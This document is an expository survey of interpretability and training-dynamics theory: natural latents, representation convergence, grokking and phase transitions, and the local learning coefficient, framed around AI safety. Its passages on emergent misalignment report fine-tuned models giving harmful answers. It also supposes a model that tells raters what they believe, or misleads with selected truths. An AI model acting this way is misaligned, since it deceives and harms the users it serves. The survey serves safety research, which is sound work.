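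Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, used description length to judge sparse autoencoders. They point out that rewarding only good reconstruction and few active entries leads to extremely wide dictionaries. Suppose each text is in one of 100 languages and on one of 100 topics. One dictionary has 200 entries, one for each language and each topic, and two are active for each text. Another has an entry for each of the 10,000 combinations, and one is active. If entries are simply on or off, naming the active ones takes 13.3 bits either way, because log₂ 100 + log₂ 100 = log₂ 10,000. As with feature splitting, the sparsity penalty favours the dictionary of combinations. Description length favours the 200-entry dictionary, which is 50 times smaller and keeps French as a single entry.

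On a standard set of handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues found that the best dictionary by this measure had entries for substantial line segments. Entries that memorised whole digits or captured tiny fragments gave longer descriptions. This result is sensible, but digits are a small test, and the shortest description of a network's activations need not be the one the network uses to compute.

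SAEs trained on the same network can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations, changing only the random starting weights. In one case, SAEs with dictionaries of 131,000 entries, trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. An older type of SAE with a sparsity penalty was more consistent across starting weights than a newer type that fixes the number of active entries. If two dictionaries for one network differ this much, comparing the dictionary entries of two different networks is a poor way to find out whether the networks share concepts.

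### When two learners must share a concept

Independently of any tool, one can ask when a concept in one mind must also be present in another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two ideal Bayesian learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between these parts with an internal variable, called a latent, and the two latents may be quite different. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

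- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ carries no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine Λ.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in either half of the container, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one half provide almost no further information about those in the other.

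The theorem guarantees that a natural latent Λ is a function of any latent Bob could use, provided that Bob's also satisfies mediation. X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ, so they share all the information in Λ. Bob's latent must contain everything they share, or it would fail to mediate, so it determines Λ too.

Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, and he can likewise use X₂. If Alice can recover her latent from any latent Bob chooses, she must therefore be able to recover it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

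A coin of unknown bias shows how far real cases fall short of the exact conditions. Suppose it is tossed 1,000 times, and let X₁ and X₂ be the first and second 500 tosses. Given the bias, the halves are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds only approximately, because estimating the bias from either half gives a typical error of √(0.25/500), or about 0.02, for a nearly fair coin. Rounding doesn't remove the problem. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the estimates from the two halves, rounded to the nearest tenth, disagree about 20% of the time. Recording only which side came up more often in each half reduces disagreement to about 2.5%, but this cruder summary no longer mediates, because among coins that mostly land heads, a first half with 90% heads still makes a second half with 90% heads more likely.

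Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows for such errors. In their example with two batches of 1,000 tosses, the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first. Any latent that makes the batches independent must then determine that side with at most twice that uncertainty, about 0.12 bits.

The guarantee has limits that matter for AI. It requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about the two observables, but a very capable model might predict things that people cannot. It doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be, so it would hold even if Bob stored everything in an encrypted form that no linear probe could read. Many pairs of observables also have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that someone still has to work out which words correspond to which latents, and that this is hard.

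### Do trained networks converge?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations approach a common model of reality, even if one network learns from text and another from images. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis and tested it on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten nearest other pictures according to a vision model. They then found the ten captions nearest to the picture's own caption according to a language model, and counted how many of these captions belonged to the pictures in the first list. The overlap with vision models was greater for better language models.

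They also found a weaker trend with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the pairwise similarities in one model with those in the other. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models get higher scores on such measures even without real agreement. Two unrelated sets of random activations, with as many dimensions as there are samples, have a linear CKA of about 0.5, and the value rises with width. Real activations vary along fewer directions, which lowers this baseline but does not remove it. Depth also raises scores because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and two models with 24 layers each have 576 pairs of layers that could match by chance.

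To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times, found the best match each time, and counted only agreement above what shuffling produced. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

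Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question even the agreement on neighbours. Finding ten neighbours among 1,024 items is a coarse test, because the set may contain no closer matches. In their replication, the average overlap was 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. When they drew the neighbours from 15 million items, the overlap fell to 0.008. A vision model might match a photograph of a car to other cars in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items, agreement stayed about the same however many items there were, as it would if the models shared broad categories and little else. They also found that the trend with language-model strength levels off for recent models.

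In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) answer Gröger and colleagues on a different point. They connected all the items in each model by the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models' trees shared. More capable models shared more links, even after correction for chance, and the trend faded only when the comparison also required the lengths of the links to agree. They infer that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. But the tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and such links make up at least half of it, so the measure is partly local.

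Together, these studies are evidence that vision and language models share broad categories, but not that they share fine structure. Comparing text models with image models is a hard test, however. In Koepke and colleagues' experiments, agreement between two models of the same kind of data held up as the collection grew, so a concept found in one language model is a better guide to another language model than to a vision model.

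### A derivation from symmetry and noise

If networks do converge, something in training must select one representation from the many that would work equally well. In a network without nonlinear functions, one layer can stretch its activations in any direction and the next can undo the stretch, leaving the output and the loss unchanged. This is a symmetry of the loss. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, argue that SGD breaks it, because a step of finite size η makes training behave as if it were minimising

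loss + (η/4) × average squared length of the gradient

where the gradient is the list of slopes for all the weights. They call the second term an effective entropy and its pull on the weights an entropic force. The name is an analogy, since the term does not count states as the entropy of a gas does. Its effect is to favour weights at which the slopes fluctuate little from one batch to the next.

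A network with two hidden neurons shows how this can align representations. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent numbers that vary equally, and let the task be to output both, with equal random noise in the target values. Network A receives (x₁, x₂) and network B receives (x₁, 100x₂). Suppose the hidden activations are (g₁x₁, g₂x₂). Any nonzero g₁ and g₂ fit equally well, because the second layer can rescale them. At a perfect fit, the gradient term is proportional to

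2(g₁² + g₂²) + K(1/g₁² + 1/g₂²)

where K is the sum of the squared input scales, 2 for A and 10,001 for B. The minimum is at g₁ = g₂ = (K/2)^(1/4), which is 1 for A and about 8.4 for B. The hidden layers are then identical apart from an overall scale, even though B's inputs were badly distorted.

This no longer holds if weight decay, rather than the gradient term, determines the solution. A still ends with (1, 1), but B ends with (1, 10), so x₂ counts ten times as much as x₁ in B's hidden layer.

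Ziyin and colleagues prove a general version for two deep linear networks, each placed between fixed layers. Every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other, up to a rotation and a change of scale, whatever their depths and starting weights. The proof assumes no weight decay, a very small but nonzero step size, and that both networks reach the lowest value of the combined objective. The networks' inputs must be reversible linear transformations of the same data, their targets must be the same, and the noise must be unrelated to the input.

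In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025), Ziyin and Chuang list conditions under which the result fails, including weight decay, differently transformed targets, features that only one network sees, and step sizes too large for training to settle in the predicted place. Several of these are common in practice. They note that real models reach a CKA of only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect alignment.

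In experiments, Ziyin and colleagues found strong alignment in six-layer networks, including nonlinear ones, trained on randomly transformed images of digits. Two vision transformers of different sizes were also clearly, though imperfectly, aligned. The theorem is valuable mainly because it shows that agreement can arise from the training algorithm alone, without pressure from the task or network size. It explains less about networks whose layers perform different functions, because the middle layers in the solved model do little more than rotate their input.

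In *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues predict that, within a single network, a layer's activations, weights and gradients come to vary along the same directions. In their account, this alignment depends on a balance between gradient noise and regularisation such as weight decay. Weight decay can therefore help to align these quantities within one network, although it disrupts agreement between different networks.

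### Human terms inside a model

If a model shares a concept with people, developers can locate that concept with labelled examples, monitor it with a probe and refer to it in instructions. Otherwise, the model may interpret an instruction in a way nobody intended. Suppose developers tell a model not to deceive users. People count a true statement chosen to mislead as deception. A model whose nearest category is "false statements" would behave well in most conversations but still mislead people with selected facts.

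Agreement on broad categories would not reveal this difference, because both versions of the concept separate ordinary lies from ordinary honesty. The theory of natural latents suggests which terms are safer. Temperature is shared because it can be measured in any part of the gas. A conversation may contain only one clue to deception, in which case the redundancy condition fails and the theorem offers no guarantee. Developers can test such a term by collecting misleading truths, lies and honest statements on the same subjects, and checking whether the model's activations group the misleading truths with the lies. They would then have to change those activations to confirm that the model uses the grouping.

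## Why do abilities and misbehaviour sometimes appear suddenly in training?

A network's loss often stays nearly flat for a long stretch of training, then drops quickly as the network learns to do something it couldn't do before. This complicates safety testing, because a test run during the flat stretch reveals little about the model after the drop.

To explain these sudden changes, theorists treat training as a dynamical system. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares training to mechanics. The weights change as an object's position does when it moves, and the slope of the loss acts as the force. Researchers know the equations of motion exactly and can record every weight at every step. But they can't solve the equations for billions of interacting weights, so the exact solutions come from much simpler networks.

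### Two weights in a row

The simplest network with a plateau and a drop has two weights, a and b. It multiplies its input x by a and then by b, so its output is abx. Suppose the right output is sx and the average of x² is 1. The loss is then ½(s − ab)², and gradient descent with very small steps moves the weights at the rates

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

The speed of each weight is proportional to the other weight. If both start near zero, both hardly move, however large the error is. If they also start equal, their product u = ab follows

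du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The same equation describes a population that grows until its food runs short. At first u grows exponentially, and it levels off as it approaches s, which gives an S-shaped curve. From a starting value u₀, it reaches half of s at time

t = (1/2s) · ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

With u₀ = 0.001, the network has half learned a pattern of strength s = 2 at t = 1.90 and one of strength s = 1 at t = 3.45. The rise from 10% to 90% takes ln(81)/(2s), or 2.2 time units for s = 1, whatever the starting value. If u₀ is 10⁻⁶ instead, the network half learns the s = 1 pattern at t = 6.91, but the rise still takes 2.2. Smaller starting weights therefore make the wait longer, so the jump looks more sudden.

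A network with a single weight would have no plateau. Its equation is du/dt = s − u, so it learns fastest at the beginning and reaches half of s at t = 0.69 for any s.

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed that the two-weight equation also governs much larger linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between the layers. They assumed uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and used the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to split the correlation between inputs and outputs into separate patterns. Each pattern links one direction in the input to one direction in the output and has a strength s. With suitable starting weights, the network learns each pattern independently along its own S-curve, the strongest first.

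Simulations that started from small random weights came close to these curves. So did a nonlinear network with tanh neurons, which learned the features of 32 items arranged in a family tree. Saxe and colleagues warn, however, that the agreement in nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

### From one plateau to the next

At a = b = 0 both rates are zero, so training that started exactly there would never leave. The point is a saddle, because the loss falls if the two weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. For a network that has to learn both patterns, s = 2 and s = 1, there is a second saddle, where it has learned all of the stronger pattern and none of the weaker one. The loss is 2.5 at the first saddle, 0.5 at the second and 0 at the end of training. With u₀ = 10⁻⁶, at t = 5 the network has learned 99.6% of the stronger pattern and 2% of the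 weaker one, and the loss is again barely falling.

Attention layers can behave in the same way. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes two simplified versions. One leaves the saddle at zero and learns everything in a single sharp drop in loss. The other has 2^d fixed points, one for each subset of the d features it could learn. It passes through some of these points during training, adding features from strongest to weakest.

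This order could matter for honesty. Suppose that "say what the rater believes" correlates more strongly with high ratings than "say what is true". A network in this regime would learn the first rule first, and would then learn the second only from the error that the first leaves. If raters seldom catch false statements, that error would be small, so the network would take a long time to learn the second rule.

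*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) extends the saddle picture to two-layer networks with nonlinear neurons and small starting weights. It divides the neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are close to zero, and active ones. Training then alternates between two steps.

On a plateau, the active neurons have settled, and each dormant neuron turns towards the direction in which its output best matches the remaining error. Kunin and colleagues call the average product of output and error the neuron's utility. For neurons that respond in proportion to small inputs, the size of the weights grows exponentially:

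d(log size)/dt = 2 × utility

Here the utility is calculated with the neuron's weights rescaled to length 1. The first neuron whose weights reach a size of about 1 becomes active, and the plateau ends. In the second step, the active neurons together reduce the loss as far as they can, which produces the drop. This changes the remaining error, and therefore the utility of every dormant neuron.

In the two-pattern example, the starting size is √(a² + b²) = √0.002 ≈ 0.045, and the utility is s/2. The waiting time is therefore −ln(0.045)/s, which puts the jumps at 1.55 and 3.11. The exact solution puts the half-way points at 1.90 and 3.45, about 0.35 later. As the starting weights shrink, this gap stays the same while the waiting times grow, so the relative error shrinks.

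Kunin and colleagues prove that the method becomes exact for very small starting weights, but only for networks like this one, where each input has its own pair of weights; there is no general proof yet. They also apply the method to modular addition, or clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. Networks solve this task by representing numbers as waves around the dial. According to the method, they learn the frequencies in order from the largest coefficient to the smallest.

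### Grokking

Some networks fit all their training examples early, do badly on new examples for a long time, and then abruptly start getting the new ones right. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 for simple mathematical tasks, including modular addition, and called it grokking. One explanation, from Vikrant Varma and colleagues, is that a network can either memorise the examples or learn the rule behind them, and the rule is the more efficient solution but takes longer to learn.

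In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) treat grokking as an equilibrium phenomenon. They add noise to gradient descent so that the weights settle into a Gibbs distribution, then calculate how that distribution changes with the amount of data, the noise or the width of the network, rather than with training time.

For addition modulo P, the order parameter x is the squared strength of one wave frequency in a neuron's weights. In suitable units, the energy is proportional to P times

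f(x) = x − gx² + x³

The first term is the penalty that weight decay puts on any nonzero weight. The second is the gain from reducing the error. This gain is quadratic because the neuron needs the same frequency for both numbers it adds, and its strength, g, rises as the noise falls. The third is an extra penalty on large weights, which Rubin and colleagues chose to keep the problem solvable.

When x is small, the first term outweighs the second and a small wave raises the function, so there is a minimum at x = 0 for every g. Once g is large enough, a second minimum forms away from zero, and at g = 2 it lies at x = 1 and is as low as the first. As g rises past 2, the favoured value of x jumps from 0 to a little above 1. This jump makes the transition first-order, like boiling and unlike the magnet's transition.

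The neurons don't all switch at once, because the first to switch reduce the error, which lowers g for the others. Rubin and colleagues compare this to compressing a vapour, where each droplet that forms relieves the pressure, so liquid and vapour coexist for a while. For P = 401 and 1,000 neurons, they calculate that the mixed state, in which only some neurons have switched, begins when the noise variance falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. The error falls by 30% over this range.

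The target in the second problem has a linear part and a smaller cubic part, both depending on the same single direction in the input. The order parameter is the overlap between a neuron's weights and that direction. Networks trained on 3,000 examples learned the cubic part once the noise variance fell below about 0.18. An infinitely wide network that behaves as a fixed kernel would need about half a million examples to learn it.

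The theory explains the sudden appearance of features better than it explains the delay in generalisation that gave grokking its name. To solve the equations, Rubin and colleagues replace the training examples with an average over all possible inputs, which removes the gap between training and test performance. They report that the same features appear in networks trained on finite data, where the gap exists.

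### When a jump is a phase transition

Physicists reserve the term "phase transition" for changes that sharpen as the system grows. Size matters because the energy is multiplied by a factor M that grows with the system. If the energy is M·f(x), the Gibbs weight of the minimum away from zero, relative to the one at zero, is about exp(−M·f), ignoring the widths of the minima.

| System size M | Relative weight at g = 1.9 | Relative weight at g = 2.1 |
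|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³⁹ | 10⁴⁸ |

Both states are common on either side of g = 2 in the smallest system, but one of them practically disappears in the largest. Rubin and colleagues made this check in their experiments on the cubic target. They scaled up the neurons, inputs and data together, and the change near 0.18 became sharper.

The two-weight network fails the same test. Smaller starting weights make its jump look sharper, but they don't change the number of weights or the equilibrium. A sudden drop in loss during training may therefore be an ordinary S-curve. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) treats Rubin and colleagues' result as a rigorous demonstration that small gradient steps can produce abrupt changes, and as support for calling jumps in language-model training phase transitions.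 Both claims go beyond the calculation, which describes two-layer networks after they have settled, not how they changed during training.

A jump can also come from the way people measure an ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known version of this argument, from Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues. They showed in 2023 that abilities that seem to appear abruptly can improve smoothly on a continuous measure. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If errors are independent and accuracy per token rises steadily from 50% to 65%, 80% and 95%, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 1.3%, 11% and 60%.

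This argument doesn't explain every jump. In the two-weight network, the loss is continuous but still has a plateau and a drop. Michaud and colleagues' small networks also learned each of their subtasks abruptly. And sometimes the all-or-nothing measure is the right one, since malware with one broken step may do no harm. Where the argument applies, it helps safety, because developers can track the smooth quantity and extrapolate it before the coarse measure changes.

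### Misbehaviour after narrow training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took finished language models and trained them further, or fine-tuned them, on examples of insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, while matched control models did not. Edward Turner and colleagues later reproduced this effect, called emergent misalignment, in a deliberately minimal setting and reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour.

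Their setting used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small added adapter. The adapter is the product of two thin matrices, A and B. At the lowest rank, 1, each matrix is a single vector. Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with rank-1 and rank-32 adapters. They used 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer, and trained the model on the risky answers, then the safe, then the risky again, or started and ended with the safe ones.

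To measure misalignment, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each, and a second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Training on risky advice made the model broadly misaligned, but Rao and colleagues could not reproduce a transition in the weights that marked the onset of misalignment. The size of the gradient spiked once, near step 200, but they considered the spike spurious. They also measured how sharply the adapter changed direction, by comparing its direction of movement over the five steps before a given point with its direction over the five steps after. This measure also peaked near step 200, but only in the first phase. Later it rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

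This is fairly good evidence that the signals are unreliable, but it comes from one model and mostly one dataset. Rao and colleagues also compare the peak from the rank-1 adapter with misalignment rates from the rank-32 adapter, which weakens the comparison because the two adapters may not change at the same step.

Rao and colleagues also found that a difference in answer length can make realignment look more lasting than it is. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model so firmly that further training on risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the realigned model again.

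The cut-off at 30 can also create a false jump. Suppose the alignment scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and their average falls steadily during training. The share of answers scoring below 30 is about 0.1% when the average is 60, 2% when it is 50, 16% when it is 40 and 50% when it is 30. Plotting the average score would show whether the model changed abruptly, but Rao and colleagues point out that alignment has no continuous and well-calibrated measure, so even the average depends on how the scoring model uses its scale.

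Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment from narrow fine-tuning also varies widely between evaluation questions. A single overall percentage could therefore hide several changes that happen at different times, or make a change on a few questions look like a change in the whole model.

It would take two more experiments to justify calling emergent misalignment a phase transition. The first is to repeat the fine-tuning on models of increasing size and check whether the change sharpens. The second is to raise the share of risky advice in small steps and then lower it again. In a first-order transition, the model should tend to stay in its old state past the crossing point in both directions, a lag called hysteresis. Rao and colleagues used a single model size and switched the data completely between training phases, so their experiment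 can't show whether either effect occurs.

### Tipping within a single answer

A model's output can also change abruptly while its weights stay fixed. In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2025) start from a single attention head and derive a formula for when an answer turns from good content to bad.

Let the vector A stand for the prompt, B for a good token and D for a bad one. The head gives each earlier token a weight proportional to the exponential of its dot product with the latest token. It adds up the token vectors with these weights, and the next token is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with the sum. If A·B is larger than A·D, the answer starts with B. After n tokens of type B, the sum points along

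e^(A·B) A + n e^(B·B) B

Each new B pulls the sum further towards B. This favours D if B·D is larger than B·B, that is, if D matches B better than B matches itself. D then takes over after n* tokens, where n* is the following ratio rounded up:

n* = (A·B − A·D) e^(A·B) / ((B·D − B·B) e^(B·B))

*Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) gives an example with A = (0.383, −0.321), B = (0.820, 0) and D = (0.866, 0.500). The third coordinate, omitted here, is zero for all three. The numerator is 0.196 and the denominator is 0.074, so the ratio is 2.65 and n* is 3. The output is B three times, then D indefinitely.

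The formula also implies that politeness makes almost no difference. Words like "please" have little to do with the subject, so their dot products with B and D are close to zero and add almost nothing to the numerator.

The answer can tip only if B·D exceeds B·B. If all token vectors had the same length, no vector could match B better than B itself, and the answer would never tip. The result is also very sensitive to D. Reducing the first coordinate of D from 0.866 to 0.830 raises n* from 3 to 14, and at 0.820 the answer never tips.

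The jump comes partly from always choosing the top-scoring token. In the example, the score of D minus the score of B rises smoothly from −0.143 after the prompt to 0.004 after three B's. If the model drew each token with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, the chance of D rather than B would rise only from 46% to 50%. Longer vectors would make this change steeper but still smooth, and nothing in the formula makes it sharper as the model grows.

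The original derivation has only one attention head, with no learned matrices for comparing tokens, no record of word order and no randomness. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, tested a version of its formula for whole models on six small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters. They represented good and bad content by the average activations for six phrases each, such as statements that the Earth is round or flat. The formula correctly predicted whether bad content came immediately or later in 16 of 18 cases, compared with 13 for always predicting "immediately".

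A lead of three cases out of 18 could easily be chance. Johnson and Huo report 15 correct out of 16 after leaving out two borderline cases, with a p-value of 0.0003, but that p-value comes from comparing the formula with a coin toss, not with the simple rule. They also found that the vectors mislead when a sentence contains a negation, since the vector for "The Earth is not flat" lies close to the one for "flat".

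In *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, Huo and Johnson (2026) replace the earlier model's single head with a calculation over many layers, and concede that the earlier model made "massive over-simplifications". The new version was right in 19 of 21 cases, on language models of up to 12 billion parameters. The tests still covered only whether an answer would go wrong immediately or later, and they used older language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. They don't show that anyone can predict the sentence at which a current assistant's answer will go wrong.

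### Looking for a warning

In the solvable networks, there is a measurable warning before the jump. With u₀ = 10⁻⁶ and s = 1, the loss has fallen by only 0.2% half-way through the wait, but the product of the two weights has grown a thousandfold. Plotting the logarithm of this product gives a straight line, from which a developer could predict the time of the jump. But they would have to know which pattern to track, which they don't if they are worried about a behaviour they haven't foreseen.

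Whether a transition gives advance warning depends partly on its type. In the magnet, the fluctuations in m grow as the temperature falls towards the critical value. Their variance is about 11/N at 10% above that value and 101/N at 1% above. A first-order transition may give no such warning. In Rubin and colleagues' function, the slope at x = 0 is 1 for every g, so a typical neuron looks the same just before the transition as it does much earlier.

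Rubin and colleagues suggest that a few untypical neurons could show how close a model is to grokking, but they did not test this. With M = 100, the relative weight of the switched state rises about a thousandfold between g = 1.8 and g = 1.9, but only to about 1 in 8,000. At g = 1.9, a network of 1,000 neurons would therefore most likely contain no switched neurons for any one frequency.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to forecasting emergent misalignment. They used a model's activations on the evaluation questions, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Developers could use this to decide which questions to check, but not to predict when the model will change. The two signals that Rao and colleagues tracked during training did not reliably coincide with the change, let alone precede it. Another candidate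 signal is the local learning coefficient, which researchers have used to mark stages in training.

None of these studies shows a signal that reliably comes before a jump in a language model's misbehaviour. A fair test would fix the signal and the alarm level in advance, then count hits and false alarms over many training runs, including runs in which the model stays aligned. This count matters because Simon and colleagues describe theories of this kind as aiming for accurate predictions of average behaviour, not worst-case guarantees. A method that correctly predicts when the jump happens in most runs could still miss a run in which it happens early.

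## Can the geometry of the loss reveal what a network has learned?

The loss of a trained network measures how well it predicts. The way the loss varies around the trained weights shows which weights could change without harming the predictions. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed in the 2000s, summarises this geometry in one number, the learning coefficient. Some safety researchers hope to use this number to detect when a network acquires new internal structure during training, even if nobody knows what structure to look for.

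A neural network can make the same predictions with different weights. For example, a network that computes abx gives the same output if a doubles and b halves. Classical statistics mostly deals with models without this property, but Watanabe's theory covers models that have it, which statisticians call singular.

### How fast the volume shrinks

Start from a trained network at a minimum of the loss, and collect all the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of that minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of this set. As the tolerance ε gets smaller, the volume usually shrinks as a power law:

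V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). In the examples below, u and v are the changes in two weights from their trained values.

If the loss exceeds its minimum by u² + v², the weights (u, v) with loss within ε of the minimum form a disc of radius √ε. The disc's area is πε, which is proportional to the first power of ε, so λ = 1. Each weight that the data fix in this way adds 1/2 to λ, so a classical model with d weights has λ = d/2.

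If the loss rises by (u + v)², a change in u can cancel a change in v. The weights that raise the loss by less than ε satisfy |u + v| < √ε, which describes a strip. The strip's width is proportional to √ε and its length does not depend on ε, so its area is proportional to √ε and λ = 1/2, even though there are two weights.

If moving a weight by u raises the loss by u⁴, the loss rises by at most ε while |u| ≤ ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

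| Rise in loss | Weights within ε | λ | Shrinkage when ε falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | disc | 1 | 100-fold |
| (u + v)² | strip | 1/2 | 10-fold |
| u⁴ | interval | 1/4 | 3.2-fold |

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the allowed error halves. They also prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of the weights' coordinates.

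The exponent λ does not measure the absolute size of the volume. A loss of 100u² confines a weight u to an interval ten times shorter than a loss of u² does, but λ is 1/2 for both. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) therefore estimates the volume itself, which allows comparisons between quite different networks.

A more basic limit is that networks can use different inputs and still have the same λ. In the earlier example, the network predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂ from two inputs that always agree, and the loss has the form (u + v)² around every point where a + b = 1. So λ measured on those data is 1/2 whether the network uses the right input or the wrong one.

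### A contest between two solutions

The Bayesian posterior has a temperature of 1/n, where n is the number of training samples, so weights whose loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum have little probability. The total Gibbs weight around a solution with loss L is roughly exp(−nL) times the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of this product is the free energy:

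F ≈ nL + λ log n

The first term favours accurate solutions and grows in proportion to n, while the second favours solutions with many equally good neighbours and grows much more slowly.

Suppose solution A has λ = 5 and solution B has λ = 20, but A's loss is higher by 0.01. A has the lower free energy as long as

0.01n < 15 log n

which holds until n is about 14,400. At 10,000 samples, the free energy of A is lower by 38, so the posterior favours A by a factor of e³⁸. At 20,000 samples, it favours B by a factor of e⁵¹. The odds go from ten to one for A to ten to one for B within about 500 samples, so the change is abrupt, like a first-order transition. A developer who tried out a training recipe on 10,000 samples would see A, and would have no hint that the full run on 20,000 samples would produce B.

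The formula omits a log log n term and a constant, and both can move the crossing. If the two solutions' constants differed by 5, the crossing would shift by about 560 samples.

If the two losses are equal, λ alone determines which solution is favoured for large n. The odds in favour of the solution with the lower λ are roughly n raised to the difference in λ. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use Watanabe's term for this preference, internal model selection. It matters for safety because, when several solutions fit the training data equally well, it would predict which one a Bayesian learner ends up with.

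### Gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner

The contest applies to an ideal learner that visits every solution in proportion to its posterior probability, whereas SGD follows one path from one starting point. Wang and Murfet say there is some support for the claim that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours, but acknowledge that it "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

In *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics …*, Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025) studied the distribution SGD settles into when run for a very long time at a fixed learning rate (step size). Their networks are scale-invariant, so multiplying all weights by the same positive number leaves the output unchanged. Many current networks come close to this because they rescale their activations between layers.

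If the noise from random batches is equally strong in every direction, the weights settle into a Gibbs distribution with the loss as energy. With a fixed learning rate, the temperature of this distribution is proportional to the square root of learning rate × weight decay × noise variance, whereas the temperature of the posterior is 1/n, where n is the number of samples. So even in this favourable case, SGD won't necessarily switch from A to B at 14,400 samples.

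In real networks the noise is uneven. Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto showed in 2018 that the weights then settle into a distribution of the form exp(−Φ/T), where the energy Φ depends on the noise as well as the loss. Sadrtdinov and colleagues use this result, but a formula for Φ is known only in special cases, such as linear regression.

Suppose, for example, that the loss is constant along a valley floor, but the batch noise has variance 1 in one half and 4 in the other. With a uniform prior, the posterior gives each half a probability of 50%, but SGD with small steps spends 80% of its time in the half with less noise because it moves out of that half more slowly.

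Sadrtdinov and colleagues then trained an image classifier with 43,692 weights for a million steps at each of many settings. Two predictions that don't require knowing Φ held up well. One was about the overall size of the weights. The other related the effects of learning rate and weight decay on the entropy of the distribution, and held to within about 3%. This is good evidence that very long training can resemble thermal equilibrium, but the energy involved is not the one in Watanabe's formula. Developers also rarely keep the learning rate fixed, so ordinary training may never reach equilibrium.

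This objection weakens predictions about which solution training will reach, but it doesn't affect the use of λ to describe the loss around weights that training has already found.

### Estimating λ by disturbing the weights

Measuring the volume directly is hopeless in a space with billions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead disturb the trained weights w* at random and record how much the loss rises. They draw weights w with probability proportional to

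exp(−τL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

where τ = n/log n is an inverse temperature and γ sets the strength of a pull towards the trained weights. The estimate is

λ ≈ τ × (average loss of the draws − loss at w*)

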